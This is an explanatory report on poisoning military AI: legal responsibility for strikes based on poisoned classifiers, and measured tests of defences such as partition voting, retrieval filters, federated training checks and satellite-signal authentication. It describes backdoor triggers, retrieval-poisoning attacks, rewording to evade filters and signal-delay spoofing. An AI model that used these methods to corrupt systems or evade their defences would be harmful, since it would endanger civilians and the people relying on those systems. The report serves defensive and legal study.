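Suppose a poisoned classifier labels the vehicles outside a clinic as rocket launchers, and a commander orders a strike that kills people there. Whether the commander broke the law depends on what the commander knew, or could have found out with feasible checks, before the strike, so the deaths alone do not prove a violation. More checks are feasible before a planned strike on a building than when a missile seems seconds away.

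The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* states that armies must always expect hacking, spoofing and ruses in war. It considers that relying on a single decision-support system is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information. A commander who compared the system's label with independent drone video and saw nothing wrong has probably made a lawful mistake. One who ignored a contradiction, or a warning that the records were out of date, as senior officers reportedly did before Minab, has a much weaker defence.

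Those who bought and tested the system may also be responsible. Nijs argues that the Article 36 review should check whether a weapon can withstand known kinds of interference, for instance by having a second means of navigation. It is debatable whether the article also covers software that only advises a commander. Even if it does, a review could miss a backdoor that ordinary tests do not reveal, and later retraining could introduce a new one. Kwik limits the owner's duty to manipulation that the owner could foresee and identify. An army that knowingly fielded a badly poisoned system could be responsible for indiscriminate attacks.

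The poisoner can point out that a human made the final decision. Kwik leaves open how this affects responsibility, but would consider whether the operator's trust in the system was reasonable and whether the poisoner could have foreseen it. That trust seems foreseeable in many cases, since poisoning a recommendation is useful only if someone is likely to follow it. But a poisoner could foresee that a commander will trust the system without foreseeing a strike on a clinic. A poisoner who only wanted the software to miss tanks has a better defence than one who trained it to detect launchers where there were none.

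The poisoner's guilt would not excuse the commander, because each side must obey the law even when the other breaks it. Both could be responsible for the same deaths, the poisoner for causing a foreseeable strike on civilians and the commander for failing to check the target.

Proving the poisoner's role would be difficult because investigators would have to show that someone altered the data, who did it, that the alteration caused the false label, and what the poisoner expected to happen. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the design of the manipulation. A backdoor that responds to something only civilians carry would be strong evidence of intent, while a general loss of accuracy could have an innocent cause.

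The army that carried out the strike would hold most of the technical evidence. It might blame an enemy for its own carelessness, or conceal a real attack to avoid revealing a weakness. The poisoner would have tried to leave no trace, and Conti describes poison planted by an insider as nearly impossible to attribute. Conti also warns that an enemy whose corrupted system killed civilians might blame the United States. If the United States had kept its operation secret, it could hardly publish the records that might show what it had and had not altered.

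## Tests of defences

The law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on which defences work. A useful test includes an attacker who knows about the defence, but many of the tests below do not.

### Records of where data came from, and screening

A provenance record shows where each file came from and who has changed it. The usual tool is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from the file's contents. If anyone alters a single pixel of a training image, the fingerprint no longer matches. A developer who stored fingerprints when first collecting images from the web would notice if someone later bought a lapsed domain and replaced the images hosted there. The check takes little computing time, but it rejects harmless images too, because websites often resize or update their pictures.

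A matching fingerprint proves only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded it. If the attacker planted the image earlier, or is an insider with authority to add records, the false data gets a valid fingerprint. Provenance is still useful after false data is discovered. If one contractor's labels turn out to be false, the developer can find everything that contractor supplied and retrain without it.

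Screening methods examine the data itself. AutoDetect, for example, looks for patches in images. Every screening method assumes something about what poisoned data looks like, so an attacker who knows the method can make the poisoned data look different.

### Retraining on trusted data

Developers often train a model on a large public collection and then on a smaller one of their own. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested whether the second stage removes a backdoor. They trained three types of network on a poisoned set of pictures, either flowers or CIFAR-10. To poison each set, they replaced 10 per cent of the pictures in the target class with pictures from other classes, which they had relabelled and marked with the trigger. About 2 per cent of the flower training set was poisoned. They then continued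 training on a clean set a quarter the size of the poisoned one.

Before the retraining, attacks succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time for several combinations of network and trigger. Afterwards the success rates fell sharply, and accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall. But one network, NasNet, still gave the attacker's answer for almost 20 per cent of pictures with a black square. The other two did so far less often, so ordinary errors probably don't explain NasNet's rate.

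The main difficulty with retraining is collecting data that the developer can trust. The clean flower set contained about 800 pictures, which may be more than an army has of a rare vehicle. The poison in this experiment was also not designed to survive retraining. The language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted weakened only slowly under clean training. An attacker who expects retraining could look for a more durable backdoor or try to poison the trusted data.

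### Models that vote

Voting among models comes with a mathematical guarantee. The developer divides the training data into, say, 100 parts and trains a separate model on each. All 100 models then classify the same image, and the most common answer is the final result. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part according to its own contents, so an added record can affect only one of the 100 models.

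Suppose 70 models label an image "ambulance" and 30 label it "troop carrier". At worst, each poisoned record makes one model switch from the first answer to the second. After k poisoned records, the vote is

70 − k to 30 + k,

and "ambulance" still wins if 70 − k is greater than 30 + k, which means that k is less than 20. An attacker who adds 19 records can therefore reduce the vote to 51 to 49 but cannot change the answer. Twenty records could produce a tie, and 21 could reverse the result. Knowing about the defence doesn't help the attacker below that limit, because the calculation already assumes the most damaging records possible.

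The guarantee falls from 19 records to nine if the attacker alters existing records, because an altered record may move from one part to another and so affect two models. The guarantee also differs from image to image. A vote of 52 to 48, for example, is safe against only one added record.

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published this method in 2020 as deep partition aggregation. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, they could guarantee that adding nine pictures to the training set would not change the answers for at least half of the test pictures. Nine is few compared with the hundreds of poisoned records in many of the training experiments. If 250 poisoned documents were distributed at random among the training sets of 100 models, about 92 of the models would receive at least one.

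The developer also has to train and run 100 models, each of which learns from a hundredth of the data. The TNO collection of 1,456 military images would give each model 14 or 15. Starting all the models from one that someone else trained would improve accuracy but void the guarantee, since a backdoor in that starting model could carry over to all 100.

### Filters for retrieved documents

Voting can also protect a system that searches documents. RobustRAG has the language model answer from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers. This works only if false documents are a minority of those retrieved, but the PoisonedRAG attack planted as many texts as the search returned. RobustRAG is also slow. In a small test by Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, it called a language model 31 to 36 times for each question.

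Munir and colleagues propose a filter that needs less computation and has up to three checks. The first uses a separate model to group the retrieved documents by meaning and keeps only the largest group. The second discards documents that open by repeating the user's question, as PoisonedRAG texts do. The third has a language model answer the question without any documents, then discards documents that strongly contradict that answer. This third check is slow and normally runs only when the first two disagree.

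The researchers tested the filter on 100 questions from each of three collections. They planted five texts per question, and each search returned 50 documents. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Question set | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filter | Correct answers, no attack | Correct under attack, no filter | Correct under attack, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67 | 3 | 76 | 33 | 74 |
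| HotpotQA | 87 | 14 | 74 | 13 | 58 |
| MS MARCO | 64 | 4 | 82 | 32 | 76 |

Most of the improvement came from looking for the repeated question, which on its own cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67 to 4 per cent. An attacker who knows this can reword the question. Nearly all the reworded texts still appeared in the search results, and the attack succeeded 32 per cent of the time on Natural Questions and 44 per cent on HotpotQA. Running the third check every time reduced the Natural Questions rate to 15 per cent but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who also know which second model the filter uses or what its thresholds are. The filter also failed when the search returned only five documents, the number used in the main PoisonedRAG experiment, because it had too few to group reliably.

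The third check relies on information from the language model's training. In a test, it returned no verdict on any of ten questions about later events. That is better than discarding true reports, but the check would not help with a question such as who holds a bridge this morning. For such questions, a military system would have to rely on the other two checks, which rewording partly defeats.

In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed poisoned documents that do not repeat the question and look more like ordinary ones to a filter. They planted ten per question and tested them against seven defences. A simple search for documents that repeat the question kept the success rates of three older attacks below 12 per cent on every model and question set. With Llama 3.1 8B, the new attack got past that defence 75 per cent of the time on HotpotQA, 40 per cent on Natural Questions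 and 28 per cent on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, its average success rate across all seven defences was 62 per cent against GPT-5.4-mini and 55 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5.

TrustRAG, the most effective of the seven, removes tight clusters of similar documents and documents that conflict with the model's own knowledge. It held the new attack to 29 per cent on HotpotQA with Llama. Jung and colleagues then measured how much TrustRAG reduces performance when there is no attack, using HotpotQA and NeoQA, whose questions concern fictional events that no model can have learned about in training. The figures are again in per cent.

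| Question set | Documents removed | Correct answers, no filter | Correct answers, TrustRAG | Correct answers, no documents at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoQA | 91.5 | 29.1 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| HotpotQA | 12.8 | 49.1 | 43.7 | 37.2 |

On NeoQA, the filter made the search almost worthless, with accuracy between about 4 and 13 per cent at every threshold. Most of this loss doesn't show on HotpotQA, because the model can answer many of its questions from memory. A closed military collection is more like NeoQA because it is full of facts that the model never learned. An army that chose a filter by its results on Wikipedia questions like HotpotQA's could end up with one that blocks most of the intelligence along with the attack.

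### Radar models trained by several parties

When several sites train a radar-image classifier together, the server receives only their model updates, so it cannot screen their images. The defence by Hou and colleagues breaks each update down into broad and fine patterns and looks for unusual differences between sites. The server uses these differences to generate training images with artificial speckle and sends the images to the sites. It also measures how much each site's updates and predictions change between rounds, gives erratic sites less weight and excludes the most erratic.

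When 10 per cent of the malicious sites' MSTAR images were poisoned, the attack succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time against the new defence. It succeeded 42.1 per cent of the time against Krum and 36.8 per cent against the median, two general-purpose defences, and 10.7 per cent against the best of the other defences. When three of the ten sites were malicious, the new defence cut the attack's success rate from 98.6 to 10.2 per cent. It was less effective on the ship images when the sites held very different mixes of ships and the malicious sites poisoned every round, but the attack still succeeded only 13.2 per cent of the time.

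The extra work raised the time for each training round on MSTAR from 13.5 to 24.7 seconds. Over the experiment's 200 rounds, that adds up to about 80 minutes instead of 45, which is little extra time for a model that an army might use for years.

The results are harder to apply to an enemy who knows the defence. Hou and colleagues tested poisoning in one round and in every round, but not malicious sites that shaped their updates to pass these checks. Such a site could try to keep its updates steady and similar to those from other sites. The method also relies on an honest server, so allied armies would have to agree that the server is honest before they used it.

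### Authenticated and encrypted satellite signals

Europe's Galileo system began offering authenticated navigation data to all users in July 2025. Each satellite sends its data with a short tag computed from the data and a secret key, then broadcasts the key about half a minute later. The receiver uses the key to recompute the tag and checks that it matches the one the satellite sent. An attacker who hears the key can't use it to forge data, because the receiver accepts only tags that arrived before the key became public. The receiver can verify the key using a digital signature. The service is free, but the receiver needs suitable software and a roughly correct clock.

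The authentication tag protects the data about the satellite's orbit and time, but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. An attacker can therefore pass on the genuine data with an added delay. The attacker cannot make a signal arrive early, but can produce the same position error by delaying all the signals by different amounts. For example, delaying one signal by 900 billionths of a second and another by 1,100 has the same effect on the position as making the first 100 billionths early and the second 100 billionths late, because the receiver treats the shared delay of 1,000 billionths as an error in its own clock. A receiver with an accurate independent clock could notice the jump in this apparent error.

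Authentication doesn't stop jamming either, because a jammed receiver gets no messages to authenticate. An attacker may also jam Galileo while spoofing GPS, as happened near Kaliningrad. The receiver then loses its authenticated signals and must either give no position or use GPS signals it cannot verify. Authentication helps in this case only if the designers make the receiver give no position or at least warn the user.

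Military signals use an encrypted ranging code, the pattern from which the receiver measures the arrival time. An outsider can't generate that code but can still rebroadcast recorded signals, which makes the victim's receiver report the recording antenna's position. To produce a position of their choice, attackers would have to separate the satellites' signals, for example with a directional antenna for each satellite, and delay each signal by a different amount. That is much harder than spoofing a civil signal. Operators must distribute keys and protect receivers from capture, so most civilians cannot use these signals. There is little public evidence of how well the signals resist rebroadcasting, since armies keep such trials secret.

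### Antennas, motion sensors and other sources

Real satellite signals come from all over the sky, but a single spoofer's signals all come from one direction. Two antennas a distance d apart can tell the difference. A signal that arrives at an angle α to the line between them travels farther to one antenna than to the other by

d·cos α.

This value differs from satellite to satellite when the signals are genuine, but is the same for all satellites when the signals come from a single spoofer. In 2014 Psiaki's group tested a two-antenna detector aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, the yacht from the 2013 trial. The detector identified the false signals from the Texas group's device.

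A receiver with more antennas can also reduce its sensitivity in the direction of an attacker, which helps against jamming too. An array of seven can in principle block up to six directions, although it may lose signals from real satellites close to those directions. Such arrays are too large or expensive for many small drones. An attacker who knows about the antennas could use several transmitters in different places, but would have to coordinate them.

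Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, so no radio transmitter can falsify them. However, their small errors build up over time, though more slowly in better, more expensive sensors. If a sensor misreads acceleration by 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error after t seconds is half of 0.01·t², or 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. A false position that drifts by half a metre per second, as in the yacht trial, is off by 30 metres after one minute, which such a sensor might just reveal. After ten minutes it is off by 300 metres, but the sensor's own error of 1,800 metres would hide the difference.

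Navigation software normally uses satellite positions to correct the sensors' drift. If an attacker moves the false satellite position slowly enough, the software may treat its growing difference from the sensors' readings as sensor error and correct the sensors towards the false position.

Checking against cameras, radar or depth soundings avoids gradual drift, since each gives a fresh reading. A drone can match its pictures to a stored map, but this works poorly at night or over featureless ground. Sources sometimes disagree even without an attack, so designers must accept either some false alarms or some missed attacks, as with the dead-reckoning detector from the yacht trial.

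Adding sources also helps less if one weakness exposes them all. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each of three sources. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.1 per cent chance of corrupting all three. If the sources share a network and access to it is enough to corrupt them all, that chance is still 10 per cent. This is why the malicious software in the ship-radar experiment could make a false echo agree with a false AIS message. Targeting software that merges many feeds also needs to be checked for shared weaknesses, because three reports on the screen may all come from one intercepted message.

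### Military systems under attack

*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that testing a system in normal conditions provides no evidence about how it will behave under attack. Testers also can't try every possible input. USD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, notes that small changes in a machine-learning system's input can cause chaotic changes in its output. Testers therefore can't assume that a system that works in two similar situations will also work in one that lies between them.

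The SABER programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is meant to test AI under more realistic conditions. Its red team, which plays the enemy, attacks self-driving ground vehicles and drones. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that earlier demonstrations took place mostly in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, the security risks of battlefield AI in operation "remain largely unknown".

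In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argues that testers have focused too much on the model and should also attack the sensors, data links and data pipeline. The plan is four months of preparation, then nine months of work on ground vehicles, including four exercises, after which the teams repeat the process with drones.

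DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the system under attack. This could help to show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge, which most experiments in this field leave open. The team must also consider effects on several sensors at once. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and a laser scanner, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras.

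DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER, whose contracts are recent. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported one worth $3.9 million in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. The results will be about autonomous vehicles. They may show whether an attack works outside the laboratory, but not whether officers would notice a false recommendation.

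There seems to be no published test of a complete military decision-support system under attack, from the false data to its users' decision. The ship-radar experiment came close on the technical side but had no crew. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, does not list Maven among its department-wide or Army programmes, although it lists other command software. Testers may have examined Maven under another heading or in secret. Legis1 reports that Congress's auditors found that staff cuts had limited the office's oversight of testing across 173 weapon programmes.

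*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government pay expert teams to try to compromise AI systems at leading companies. The proposal is based on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools. It does not specify how such a team could test the poisoning of a language model's original training data. The team would have to plant its documents before the company trained the model, and then remove them or keep that model out of use. Retrieval poisoning would be much easier to test, because the team could add false reports to a copy of a document collection and see the same day whether analysts relied on them.
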